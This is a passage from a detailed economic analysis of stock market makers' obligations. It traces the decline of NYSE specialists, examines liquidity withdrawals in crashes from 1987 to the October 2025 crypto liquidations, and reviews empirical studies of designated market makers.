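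The dollar amounts are less certain than the pattern. The records did not identify the specialist's trades, so Panayides had to infer them, along with the specialist's inventory at the start of each day. The data also cover only three months of trading in heavily traded stocks, so they are weak evidence about thinly traded ones. Still, as the model predicts, the study found that specialists paid for the obligation with profits from trading when it did not bind. Anything that reduced those profits would also reduce their ability to carry the obligation.

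### Decimal pricing

The first large reduction came when US exchanges switched to pricing stocks in cents, a change they completed in 2001. Stocks had traded in eighths of a dollar and later in sixteenths, so the spread could not be narrower than 6.25 cents. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2005), in *Securities Markets*, examined 300 NYSE stocks before and after the change. Their average quoted spread fell from 15.39 cents to 4.18 cents. For the most active stocks, it fell by 81%, to 2.77 cents. A specialist who bought 1,000 shares at the bid and resold them at the ask earned about $154 on average before the change and about $42 afterward.

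Smaller price increments also made it cheaper to step ahead of another trader. When an investor bids $50.00 for 10,000 shares, another trader can bid $50.01, buy first, and sell to the investor at $50.00 if the price starts to fall. The second trader risks one cent a share, compared with 6.25 cents when prices moved in sixteenths. Large investors responded by showing fewer of their orders, which left specialists with less information about where the market was heading.

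The NYSE figures that GAO collected show what happened to the specialist firms:

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | After-tax profit ($ million) | Fines included in that result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2,136 | 708 | none listed |
| 2001 | 1,776 | 414 | none listed |
| 2002 | 1,645 | 397 | none listed |
| 2003 | 987 | 3 | 147 |
| 2004 | 902 | −38 | 109 |

The fines caused the specialist firms' loss in 2004, the first since the exchange began keeping such records in 1988. Without the fines, the firms would have made about $71 million, still only a tenth of their profit in 2000. The number of specialist firms fell from 25 in 1999 to seven in 2004. Their participation rate, the shares they bought and sold divided by twice the total volume, fell from 15.1% in 2001 to 10.2% in 2004.

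Decimal pricing can't explain all of this. Revenue fell 40% in 2003 alone, two years after the switch, and participation rose in the first year of decimal prices before falling. GAO also pointed to falling share prices, competition from electronic trading venues and investors' growing use of trading software. In January 2002, the NYSE began selling OpenBook, a data feed that showed waiting orders to people away from the floor. The specialist thus lost much of his private view of the order book within a year of losing the wide spread. Hendershott and Moulton date the noticeable decline of floor trading to about that time.

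Nasdaq's market makers, who had no monopoly like the specialists', did even worse. Their revenue from making markets in Nasdaq stocks fell from $9.0 billion in 2000 to $2.5 billion in 2004. One broker told GAO that it had made no profit from this business in three years and continued only to offer customers a full service. A firm can finance market making from its other business in this way, but only as long as that business can bear the cost.

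### Regulation NMS and faster rivals

The NYSE still handled 79.1% of the trading in its listed stocks in January 2005. An old rule protected that position by requiring brokers to send an order to whichever exchange showed the best price, which was usually the NYSE. The specialist could then take up to 30 seconds to decide what to do with the order, and the price might have changed by then.

In April 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules for trading across competing exchanges. It protected a quote only if a computer could execute against it immediately, so other venues could now ignore a specialist's manual quote even if it was better than theirs. To keep its quotes protected, the NYSE introduced large-scale automatic execution through its Hybrid Market between October 2006 and January 2007. Most orders no longer waited for the specialist, who lost most of the advantage of acting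 last.

According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the average time to execute a small order on the NYSE fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009, and the exchange's share of trading in its own listings fell to 25.1%. Because total trading in those stocks nearly tripled between 2005 and 2009, the NYSE's own volume fell only slightly, from roughly 1.7 billion to 1.5 billion shares a day, while the growth went to other venues. Hendershott and Moulton found that floor traders also lost most of their share of NYSE volume, with specialists and floor brokers together falling from more than half in early 1999 to less than 10% by the middle of 2007.

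The new competitors were high-frequency firms, which placed their computers next to the exchanges' and bought faster data feeds. They earned the spread plus a rebate that many exchanges paid to traders whose waiting orders were executed. They often cancelled 90% or more of their orders, many within a second. The SEC observed that these firms had largely replaced specialists but had neither their privileges nor their obligations. A dealer who trades directly with customers may feel pressure to keep serving them in bad conditions, the SEC noted, but a firm that trades anonymously on an exchange has no such customers.

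Such rivals can reduce a market maker's profit without quoting better prices if they are better at avoiding informed traders. Suppose 100 orders arrive on a calm day, five of them from informed traders. If fast firms trade with 50 of the uninformed customers, the specialist is left with 50 orders, including all five informed ones. The informed share of his orders doubles from 5% to 10%, which eliminates the profit of five cents a share that was supposed to pay for bad days.

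The obligation had also come to benefit people who did not pay for it. An investor could spend calm times trading on another exchange, where the spread might be slightly better, and still sell to the specialist when that exchange ran out of buyers. The NYSE handled a quarter of the trading in its listed stocks, so it could no longer recover the cost of a market-wide service from its own customers.

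### What DMMs receive

The main gain for DMMs in 2008 was parity, an equal place when the exchange divides up an incoming order. Before then, the specialist had to let customers' orders at the same price trade first. Under the new rule, according to a 2015 NYSE filing with the SEC, the DMM counts as one participant, as does each floor broker, and all the orders in the electronic book together count as one more. Suppose a DMM, one floor broker and 20 outside investors are all bidding $50.00 for at least 300 shares each, and none of them has priority for having set the price. If someone sells 900 shares, the DMM gets 300, the floor broker gets 300, and the 20 investors share the remaining 300.

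This is valuable on calm days, when buying at the bid tends to be profitable, but it makes outside investors wait longer for a trade. The DMM is also the only market maker assigned to the stock on the exchange and can use the hidden capital commitment schedule. In 2008 the SEC thought DMMs would also keep a small informational advantage as long as some trading was still done by hand on the floor.

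Rebates are a weak form of payment for the obligation. US rules cap the fee an exchange can charge for trading against its best displayed quote at 0.3 cents a share, and rebates usually come out of that fee. At 0.3 cents, a market maker would need rebates on 100 shares to cover the 30-cent loss on one share in the earlier example. And if every trader can earn the same rebate, competition turns it into narrower spreads, leaving nothing to cover losses on bad days. Only an extra payment to the firm with the obligation helps to finance it. The NYSE makes some such payments for exchange-traded products. According to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Rolls Out Monthly Rewards Boost for Dedicated Market Makers* (2025), the exchange gives DMMs monthly credits, including one of $4,000, for meeting quoting targets in newly listed products, and in June 2025 it extended the credits to as long as three years after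 listing.

The smaller payment comes with a smaller duty. Bessembinder and colleagues point out that the NYSE's quoting percentage requires DMMs to match the best price some of the time, but never to improve on it. A cap on the spread would require them to improve on it whenever everyone else's quotes were wider than the cap.

### When an obligation is worth paying for

Bessembinder and colleagues explain why paying to cover a market maker's losses can be worthwhile. They extend the Glosten-Milgrom model by letting investors decide whether a trade is worth the spread. An investor who needs cash may be willing to give up 30 cents a share to sell, but not 50 cents. The market maker's loss to an informed trader is that trader's gain, so the two cancel out. But when a wide spread stops an investor from selling to a buyer who values the share more, both lose the benefit of the trade.

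In their model, a company sells shares to investors, who may later want to trade again. Each investor has a personal reason to buy or sell, worth up to $1 a share. For the share worth $99 or $101, with a 40% chance that an investor is informed, their formulas give a competitive half-spread of 50 cents. This is wider than the 40 cents in the simpler model because half of the uninformed investors now choose not to trade, so a higher proportion of those who do trade are informed.

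Suppose the company pays a market maker to quote a half-spread of 25 cents instead. Three-quarters of the uninformed investors now trade. The market maker expects to lose 15 cents for each share issued, so the company has to pay it that amount. But investors will pay 17.5 cents more for the share at the start, because they know reselling it will cost them less. The company gains 2.5 cents per share.

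A stricter obligation isn't necessarily better. With a half-spread of ten cents, the payment rises to about 29 cents and the company's net gain falls to 1.6 cents, because informed investors respond to the narrow spread by making trades that benefit them but add nothing overall. The best half-spread rises with the share of informed investors, from about five cents when 10% are informed to 25 cents when 40% are. The model therefore supports a market maker that widens its quotes under stress, but only about half as far as competing firms would. If more than two-thirds of investors are informed, a very tight cap leaves the company worse off than having no contract.

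The argument covers only the part of the spread that comes from adverse selection. Holding shares that nobody else wants is a real cost, and if that cost explains the wide spread, forcing the spread down wastes money. The distinction matters in a crash, when inventory risk and adverse selection both rise and are hard to separate. The model also assumes that the market maker keeps its promise, but in practice a firm that has already received its fee has a reason to withdraw when its losses grow.

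*Market Making Contracts, Firm Value, and the IPO Decision* (Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng, 2015), the published version of the 2012 draft, concludes that competition fails most when the company's value is very uncertain and some investors know much more than others. Poor liquidity can then discourage a company from selling shares to the public. Many stock exchanges outside the United States allow companies to pay for market making in their own shares, and researchers have measured the effects of these contracts. In the United States, a rule of FINRA, which oversees brokers, prohibited such payments in 2012. The NYSE and Nasdaq were then asking for exemptions for some exchange-traded funds, and critics objected that the payments would distort market forces.

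### The case for leaving it to competition

Investors in actively traded stocks benefited from the changes that ruined the specialists. Of the 23 institutional investors that GAO interviewed, 20 said their trading costs had fallen or stayed the same since decimal pricing began. Small investors gained more clearly, because their orders usually fill at a single price, so a narrower spread benefits them directly. The $2.1 billion that specialist firms took in during 2000 came largely from the people trading these stocks. *What do we know about high frequency trading*, a review of the research, gives the economic argument that automated firms can match buyers and sellers at lower cost and pass the savings on, although their speed can also expose slower traders to adverse selection.

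Competition also works best in heavily traded stocks, where an obligation is least likely to matter. Many firms quote these stocks, most traders in them are uninformed on an ordinary day, and anyone who buys can resell within seconds, so a cap on the spread would rarely bind. Paying a specialist through wider spreads every day for help on a few days a year would be poor value unless the help was substantial.

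The evidence from the Hybrid Market is less favourable to automation. Hendershott and Moulton compared 500 NYSE stocks with 500 similar Nasdaq stocks during the change and found that spreads and short-lived price swings on the NYSE rose relative to those on Nasdaq. The published version, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011), attributes the wider spreads to greater adverse selection and also finds that prices became more efficient. These results concern automation and the decline of the floor, and don't isolate the effect of the specialist's obligation. But they show that the specialists and brokers on the floor had provided something that faster trading did not immediately replace.

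Average trading costs are also a poor guide to the days when an obligation would bind, because most trading takes place in calm markets. In its 2010 release, the SEC asked whether high-frequency firms provided "phantom liquidity" that disappeared when investors most needed it, and whether some of these firms should have obligations. Competition lowers the price of trading on ordinary days by removing the surplus that specialists used to earn on those days and that covered their losses on bad days.

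## Crashes in which liquidity disappeared, 1987 to 2025

Four crashes show what market makers did when it was most expensive to keep bidding. In October 1987 the NYSE's specialists still had a duty to support prices and privileges that compensated them for it, while few market makers had either in the crypto crash of October 2025.

### October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, after losing about 10% over the three previous trading days. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a pro-cyclical strategy that called for selling more stock index futures, and sometimes the stocks themselves, each time prices fell. SEC chairman Ruder (1988) told a Senate committee in *Concerning the October Market Break* that portfolio insurers sold at least 39.9 million shares that Monday.

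NYSE specialists had a duty to trade against the fall in prices "so far as practicable", and as a group they did. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady reconstructed their trading from the exchange's records. The table, from the *Brady Report* (1988), shows their net purchases (purchases minus sales) and their buying power, the value of stock they could still have bought with their own and borrowed money.

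| Date | Change in the Dow | Net purchases ($ million) | Buying power at the close ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | −3.8% | 143 | 2,329 |
| 15 October | −2.4% | 59 | not available |
| 16 October | −4.6% | 85 | 2,308 |
| 19 October | −22.6% | 486 | 852 |
| 20 October | +5.9% | −458 | 1,248 |

The task force could follow the specialists in 31 stocks through the day. In the first hour and a half on Monday, they bought a net 1.6 million shares for about $70 million. They sold about two-thirds of that amount during a rally before noon. Over the next three hours, the Dow lost roughly another 8%, and they were slight net sellers. The Dow fell 11% in the last hour, and they bought again, but only about half as many shares as in the morning. One specialist bought 63,900 shares in that hour without selling any, and his stock still dropped more than 10%.

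Of the 31 specialists, 18 generally traded against the market's moves on Monday, eight traded with them, and five took hardly any position. One of the eight sold 51,700 shares in the last hour as his stock fell from about $118 to $106. By Tuesday, only 12 traded against the market's moves, 12 traded with them, and seven mostly stood aside.

The NYSE's tick test, which the SEC had criticized in 1963, did not detect any of this. In a sample of 67 stocks, the test classified 92% of specialists' trades on Monday as stabilizing, slightly above the normal rate of about 90%.

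Specialists thought the task force's measures were unfair. Robert Fagenson, a partner in a specialist firm, gave an example in the Los Angeles Times' *Stock Specialists Defend Role in Market Crash*. A specialist might buy a stock as it fell from $50 to $40, sell much of his inventory to a bargain hunter at $40.50 late in the day, and be counted as a net seller. This is a fair objection to the daily totals, which counted 30% of specialists in a sample of 50 large companies as net sellers on Monday. It is a weaker objection to the half-hourly records, which would show his purchases as the price fell.

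Tuesday's net sales also look less damaging in the half-hourly records. Specialists in the 31 stocks sold a net 1.5 million shares in the first hour, while the Dow was rising about 8%, and bought a net 582,000 between 11 a.m. and noon, while it was falling 6%. Both were in the stabilizing direction. But specialists also set the opening prices, and about a third of those in the larger sample opened their stocks far above Monday's close, after which prices fell straight back. The task force called these openings apparent misjudgments. A specialist with unwanted shares also stood to gain from selling them at a high opening price.

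By Monday's close, 13 of the 55 specialist firms had no buying power left, assuming, as the task force did, that a specialist had to cover 25% of the value of his positions with his own liquid assets. On that assumption, each dollar of stock he bought reduced his buying power by a dollar, and each dollar he lost on stock he already held reduced it by about three. The 13 firms had started the previous Wednesday with an average of $3.9 million in spare liquid assets, compared with $12.6 million for the others, and firms in both groups had since lost an average of about $6.7 million. The 13 appear to have added slightly more to their positions than the others, so they probably ran out because they kept buying with less capital.

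All 13 told the NYSE before Tuesday's opening that they had found new capital or financing, but they were depending on lenders who had made no firm commitment, and some banks were slow or reluctant to lend. The SEC's Special Study had described a similar weakness in 1962, when a firm that financed a specialist on the American Stock Exchange ended the arrangement with too little notice to prevent disruption in several active stocks. At 8:15 on Tuesday morning the Federal Reserve said it was ready to supply liquidity to the financial system, and the task force believed far worse could have followed without it.

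Time's *The Crash* estimated that specialists might have lost as much as $750 million. The task force's figures suggest a smaller loss, since the firms' total liquid assets fell from $808 million on Friday to $550 million on Monday. But the NYSE collected those figures by telephone, and errors in trade records affected them.

Nasdaq dealers did not have the same duty. A dealer had to trade only 100 shares at its quoted price and could drop a stock and return two days later. During October, the number of market-making positions on Nasdaq fell by 15%. Some dealers stopped answering their telephones, though the task force could not tell how many were avoiding calls and how many were overwhelmed. Nasdaq's trading volume averaged 83% of the NYSE's in the weeks before the crash, but only 37% on Monday. Technical failures explain part of this relative decline, because the systems that executed small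 orders could not trade the top 50 stocks for an average of 43% of the day.

The floor traders who made markets in stock index futures in Chicago had no duty to stabilize prices either, but they bought a net $221 million of futures on Monday, mostly while prices were falling. They stopped buying at about 2:30 p.m., while NYSE specialists, who had such a duty, were still net buyers in the last hour. This is some evidence that the duty kept specialists buying for longer, although the two markets also differed in how traders financed and settled their positions.

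Ruder thought most specialists performed satisfactorily on Monday and generally less well on Tuesday. He also thought it unrealistic to expect any one group to hold back such selling in a $3 trillion market. Before the crash, the specialists' entire buying power was $2.3 billion, less than 0.1% of the market's value.

### 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) described two liquidity crises, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The first was in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, and the second was in individual stocks. The firms that did most of the market making in the E-Mini had no obligation to continue.

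That afternoon a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. Varma (2010) explains in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* that the company's program was set to account for 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had sold as many contracts once before, using traders as well as algorithms that considered price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

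A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume can speed up without any increase in demand from investors. Suppose it sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If investors and market makers trade 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency firms then start passing contracts among themselves and volume rises to 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even if no new investor has arrived to buy.

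In the E-Mini, high-frequency traders and others absorbed the first sales, and then many of the high-frequency firms began selling as well. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 p.m., high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The joint report compared this to a game of hot potato.

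Most of these firms kept trading in the E-Mini during the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every E-Mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before, and found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. These firms normally hold small positions for short periods. According to the joint report, the 16 high-frequency accounts rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts between them, or 4% of what the fund was selling. A duty to keep trading as usual would have changed little, because they were already doing so. A duty to absorb the sale would have had to require them to hold much larger positions for much longer, and they would have needed the capital to do it.

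CME Group (2010), which runs the E-Mini market, objected to the emphasis on one seller, whose 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. But volume overstates how much a market can absorb when the same contracts keep changing hands. The sale was very large compared with the number of contracts that intermediaries were willing to hold.

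A five-second trading halt ended the fall in the E-Mini. The exchange's software imposed it at 2:45:28, after detecting that the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders. The contract reached its low for the day at that moment (IFM, 2011). Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

In individual stocks, registered market makers had an obligation, but a stub quote was enough to satisfy it. The NYSE's designated market makers had a broader duty, but by then most trading in NYSE-listed stocks took place elsewhere. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading automatically after an unusually large price move, and their staff then had to decide whether to resume. According to the joint report, some firms carried on, some widened their spreads or offered fewer shares, and some withdrew completely.

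During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, some trading firms doubted their data. The NYSE's public quotes in 1,665 securities were at least 5 to 20 seconds late for more than five minutes, starting at 2:44 p.m., according to ForexLive (2010). S&P 500 futures had just fallen about 3% in three minutes. At that rate, a 20-second-old quote for a $100 stock is wrong by about 33 cents, several times a normal spread. A firm seeing such quotes cannot easily tell whether the cause is a crash or a technical fault.

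With other bids gone, investors' orders to sell at any price were filled at the stub quotes. Some shares sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. The exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level.

The cancellations protected investors, but the prospect of them gave market makers another reason to stay away, because the exchanges chose the 60% threshold only after trading had closed. Suppose a market maker bought a $40 stock for $15 during the crash and resold it at $35 as the price recovered. The exchange canceled the purchase because it was 62.5% below the earlier price, but the sale stood because it was only 12.5% below. The market maker now owed a share it did not own, and if the stock was back at $40, it lost $5 on a trade that had stabilized the market. Had it bought at $17 instead, the purchase would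 have stood and it would have kept its profit.

### 24 August 2015

The stub quotes were gone by 2015 because the quoting bands adopted after the crash had banned them. Limit Up-Limit Down, a mechanism the SEC approved in 2012, also prevented trades at absurd prices. Under it, exchanges set a band around a reference price, which is the average price of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes. In 2015 the band was 5% either way for the largest stocks and many funds and 10% for most others, and twice as wide near the opening and the close.

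If the reference price is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. When sellers are offering shares at $95 and buyers don't take them all within 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens the stock with an auction. The band moves with the price, so it slows a sudden drop but doesn't limit the total fall. A stock that falls steadily by 1% a minute stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average and never triggers a pause, yet it loses a quarter of its value in half an hour.

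On the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, US stocks opened much lower after sharp falls in foreign markets. The worst damage was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of stocks or other assets and trade on an exchange like stocks. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, a reprint of the SEC's research note on the day, counts 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities. Markets Media reported that one SEC commissioner quoted an estimate that funds accounted for more than 1,000 pauses, about 85% of the total. About a fifth of exchange-traded products fell by 20% or more at some point, compared with about one in twenty company stocks. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

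A fund's price should not easily fall below the value of its holdings, because market makers profit from closing the gap. If a fund's shares cost $90 and its holdings are worth $95, a market maker can buy the fund, sell the same stocks short and collect the difference. But it must know what the holdings are worth and be able to sell them, and that morning market makers often could do neither.

Many NYSE stocks opened late. The NYSE had declared an extreme volatility condition before the opening, so designated market makers did not have to publish likely price ranges. Suppose each share of a fund represents ten stocks that were worth $10 each on Friday, or $100 in total. On Monday six of the stocks are trading 5% lower and four have not opened. If the other four also open 5% lower, the fund share is worth $95. If they open 20% lower, it is worth $89. A market maker that bids $94.90 may be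 overpaying by almost $6 a share, and it can hedge only 60% of what it buys because it cannot sell the four unopened stocks. It would be sensible for the firm to bid below $89 or not bid at all.

A designated market maker who delayed an opening was arguably meeting an obligation, because when a stock has far more sellers than buyers, waiting for buyers can produce a more orderly price than opening at once. But every late opening also left market makers in funds without a price they needed, and obligations that apply to one stock at a time don't address that effect.

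Pauses in the funds themselves had a similar effect. A market maker might buy one fund and sell a similar one as a hedge. If the exchange paused the second fund before the hedge was complete, the firm bore the whole risk for at least five minutes. With hundreds of pauses, many of them repeats in the same fund, the cautious choice was to reduce bids in funds that were still trading. Sellers then pushed those funds to the edge of their bands as well.

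The auctions that followed the pauses also delayed the recovery. Most funds were listed on NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, which limited how far a price could move when trading resumed. Under a 5% limit, a fund worth $95 that had fallen to $70 could reopen at no more than $73.50, even if a buyer offered $90. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported the SEC's finding that these auctions left many orders unfilled. The SEC also found that the limits slowed the funds' rebound and added to volatility.

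The obligation to quote did little to help. Near the opening, market makers in large stocks and many funds could bid up to 20% below the best bid, but trades were allowed only within 10% of the reference price. With a reference price of $100 and a best bid of $99.95, a market maker could comply by bidding $79.96, even though trades below $90 were not allowed.

The experience does not show that halts are harmful in general. The E-Mini pause of 2010 lasted five seconds and affected one contract, so traders could quickly find out whether buyers were still there. In 2015 hundreds of separate pauses started and ended at different times in securities whose prices depend on one another. Halting everything at once avoids that problem, but Ruder warned in 1988 that fixed limits for the whole market might cause traders to sell faster as prices approached them. China introduced such limits in January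 2016. They stopped trading on their first day, and the authorities suspended them within the week.

### 10 October 2025

Much of crypto trading takes place in perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on a token's price with borrowed money. On 10 October 2025 the US government announced large tariffs on Chinese imports, and exchanges closed out more than $19 billion of positions funded with borrowed money within 24 hours. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) calls this the largest such loss in crypto's history. Bitcoin fell 18% from its peak, and many smaller tokens fell much further.

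No specialist had a duty to buy. Some market makers had contracts with exchanges or with the companies behind particular tokens, but most provided liquidity voluntarily. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) calculated the "effective number" of liquidity providers for each token, a count that is lower when a few large firms dominate. The average fell from 8.7 at 18:00 UTC to 5.2 at 20:00 and 2.8 at 21:00. Over the same three hours, the largest provider's share of liquidity in a typical token rose from 24% to 51%. By 21:00, 73% of tokens had an effective number below three. The average was back up to 6.9 at midnight.

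These figures measure how concentrated the order books were, not how much money was left in them. But a book that depends on one firm for half its liquidity can empty when that firm leaves. The study found that concentration made large orders move prices much further than the book's total size would suggest.

Exchanges were among the heaviest sellers. Suppose a trader puts up $10 to hold a token worth $100. If the price falls by 9%, the exchange closes the position by selling at about $91, and the trader's deposit covers the loss. In a crash there may be no buyer at $91. If the exchange can sell only at $85, the loss exceeds the deposit by $5. Exchanges keep insurance funds to cover such shortfalls.

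When the insurance fund runs out, the exchange turns to automatic deleveraging, closing other traders' winning positions early and using part of their profits to cover the remaining losses. In a falling market, the winners are short sellers, who profit when the price falls. The crypto exchange Huobi appears to have introduced the method in 2015, according to *Autodeleveraging* (2025). BitMEX, another exchange, used it in March 2017, when Bitcoin fell by about 30% in five minutes and exhausted its insurance fund. On 10 October several exchanges used it at the same time.

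This can ruin a market maker's hedge. Suppose a firm buys a token for $100 on one exchange and shorts a perpetual future at $100 on another, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. When the price falls to $85, the firm has lost $15 on the token and gained $15 on the future. The second exchange then closes the future at $90, the price at which the bankrupt trader's deposit ran out. The firm keeps only $10 of its gain, so it is down $5, and it still owns the token. If the price then falls to $70, it loses another $15.

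The firm can limit its losses by selling the token immediately, which pushes the price down further, or by selling another future, if it can find a buyer. It also has good reason to stop bidding, since it can no longer be sure of hedging what it buys next.

Exchanges use a fixed rule to choose whose positions to close. Binance ranks traders by profit and leverage (*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, 2026), so those with large gains on small deposits are among the first to have their positions closed. A market maker that uses its capital sparingly can easily be one of them. The exchange sees its profitable bet on falling prices but not the losing half of the hedge, which is on another exchange.

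On Hyperliquid, whose trades are publicly visible, deleveraging closed $2.05 billion of positions that day, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). The closures were concentrated in the five minutes after 21:16 UTC and included waves of $177 million, $93 million and $387 million. The first wave mostly affected smaller tokens, and the last mostly affected Bitcoin, Ether and two other large tokens. The $2.05 billion includes speculators' winning bets as well as market makers' hedges, so it is an upper limit on the value of the hedges closed.

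The effective number of liquidity providers had already fallen sharply by 20:00, more than an hour before Hyperliquid's deleveraging began, which suggests that broken hedges did not start the withdrawal. Some firms may have left because they expected losses, and others because they knew Hyperliquid's published deleveraging rule and could see that their hedges were at risk. Deleveraging then gave the remaining firms another reason to leave.

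Traditional futures markets rarely have to close winning positions. Their clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee the trades, can also draw on default funds and other reserves, as *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026) points out. Crypto exchanges depend more on each trader's deposit and an insurance fund. Hyperliquid may have lost business because it closed winning positions. *Autodeleveraging* found that the value of open positions on Hyperliquid was down by almost half after the crash, while on Binance it had returned to its earlier level. But Binance closed winning positions too, so that alone can't explain the difference.

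### Why market makers left

Market makers stopped buying in these crashes because they ran out of capital, expected to lose money, distrusted their data, or lost their hedges. An obligation to quote directly addresses only the expectation of loss. Some specialists in 1987 sold into the fall even though they had money left, and some firms in 2010 could have kept bidding for stocks but chose to wait. More of them might have stayed in the market if the penalty for leaving had been larger than the loss from staying, or if somebody had paid them to stay. The obligation would have had to specify a meaningful price and quantity, since stub quotes and bids for 100 shares satisfied the rules at the time.

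A firm with no money cannot meet a duty to buy, but requiring firms to hold more capital can make such shortages less likely. The 13 specialist firms that ran out of money in 1987 were short by an average of $2.7 million each, or about $36 million in total. Ruder recommended higher capital requirements and, for some specialists, bank credit committed in advance. These measures would have kept the weaker firms going but would not have stopped the crash, because the selling was too large for the specialists to absorb. Portfolio insurers sold $1.6 billion of stock that Monday, valued at about $40 a share, roughly what specialists paid in the last hour. All the specialist firms together finished the day with $852 million of buying power.

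Distrust of data is partly within a firm's control. An exchange could require market makers to keep a second source of prices and to respond to doubtful data by quoting a wider spread for fewer shares instead of leaving the market. It could not reasonably require normal quotes from a firm that doesn't know the price. Exchanges themselves can provide much of the remedy by delivering quotes on time and announcing in advance which trades they will cancel.

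Market makers lose their hedges mostly because of how markets are designed. No obligation on a market maker would have opened trading in the stocks that a fund held, or stopped a crypto exchange from closing the firm's futures positions. A firm that has to keep buying without a hedge is betting its own capital on a recovery, so the obligation becomes much more expensive just when the firm is least able to limit its losses. Exchanges could coordinate their halts, or consider a firm's positions elsewhere before closing its hedge.

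The European rules on market-making agreements already excuse a firm for some problems with data, capital or hedging, but not for merely expecting to lose money. These reasons are hard to separate in practice, because a falling price simultaneously reduces a firm's capital, makes further losses more likely and gives it reason to doubt its data. A firm that left the market to avoid a loss can plausibly blame its data feed, and the exchange has little basis for disagreeing unless it has records of what the firm saw and when.

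## Measured effects of obliging market makers

Crashes are a poor test of a market maker's obligations, because nobody can observe how far the same market would have fallen without them. Researchers have instead compared stocks, or periods, that are similar except for the market maker's duties. Most of these comparisons come from ordinary trading days, and many involve small companies.

### Two outages in July 2015

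In the week of 6 July 2015, unrelated technical faults stopped trading at different times on the NYSE, where every stock has a designated market maker (DMM), and on another US exchange that relied on voluntary liquidity providers. Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi (2017), in *Designated market makers still matter*, used the two halts to measure what DMMs contribute. Liquidity fell across the whole market when the NYSE halt removed the DMMs, even though every other exchange was open, but it did not change when the other halt removed the voluntary providers.

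Market makers normally leave because conditions are getting worse, so it is hard to tell whether their absence widened the spread or the wider spread drove them out. A technical fault removes them for a reason unrelated to prices. The second outage also serves as a control. Closing any exchange removes some quotes and forces brokers to send their orders elsewhere. If that alone had raised trading costs, both halts should have raised them.

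The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth Before, During and After* (2016) gives figures for the NYSE halt, which lasted from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. on 8 July. Between 11:24 and 11:43, the average quoted spread in NYSE-listed company stocks rose 47%, from 18.3 to 26.9 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or from about 9 cents to 13 cents on a $50 stock. Spreads in Nasdaq-listed stocks rose by less than 2%. Investors kept trading but paid more, and the day's volume in NYSE-listed stocks was normal for that year.

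Spreads rose most for small companies' stocks, by 51%, compared with 33% for the largest companies. This was partly because the NYSE alone had shown the best price for 10% to 25% of the day in the least traded 30% of its stocks, and closing the exchange removed that price. In large stocks, other exchanges usually matched the NYSE's price, and the main loss was in the number of shares on offer.

DMMs are not the only difference between the NYSE and the other exchange. Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng (2018), in *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality*, point out that the NYSE is the listing exchange for these stocks, that traders have traditionally looked to it for prices, and that some firms keep their computers close to its servers. Any of these could explain why its closure hurt more. Clark-Joseph and colleagues found that spreads widened more in stocks where DMMs had handled a larger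 share of the trading, which supports the DMM explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

### Separating the duty from the payment

Bessembinder and colleagues avoid the problem by using a threshold in the NYSE's rules. If a stock traded fewer than a million shares a day in the previous month, the DMM's quoting minimum rises from 10% to 15%. At the time of the study, the DMM also earned a rebate of 0.35 cents a share on such a stock instead of 0.30. The DMM's terms therefore change when a stock's average daily volume goes from 990,000 shares one month to 1,010,000 the next, even though the stock has hardly changed.

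Between September 2009 and December 2013, 756 stocks spent time on both sides of the threshold. Quoted spreads, which averaged ten or eleven basis points, were 0.94 basis points narrower under the stricter terms. Effective spreads, which Bessembinder and colleagues calculated from the prices investors got, were 0.87 basis points narrower. They found no comparable difference at invented thresholds of 500,000 and 1.5 million shares.

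They estimate the saving at about $817,000 per company a year, but they count the full effective spread as the cost of each trade. That spread is the cost of buying and then reselling, so a single trade costs half as much and the saving is nearer $409,000. The extra rebate was worth only 0.13 basis points, so DMMs passing it on to investors can't explain the whole improvement.

Most of the improvement took place on other exchanges, and the NYSE lost market share. Suppose a firm on another exchange buys 500 shares from an investor. If a DMM bids at the best price more often, the firm can expect to resell the shares sooner, so it takes less risk and can quote a narrower spread. A small duty on one firm can therefore improve the quotes of firms that have no duty. But when one market maker leaves, the others find it harder to resell what they buy, which gives them a reason to leave too.

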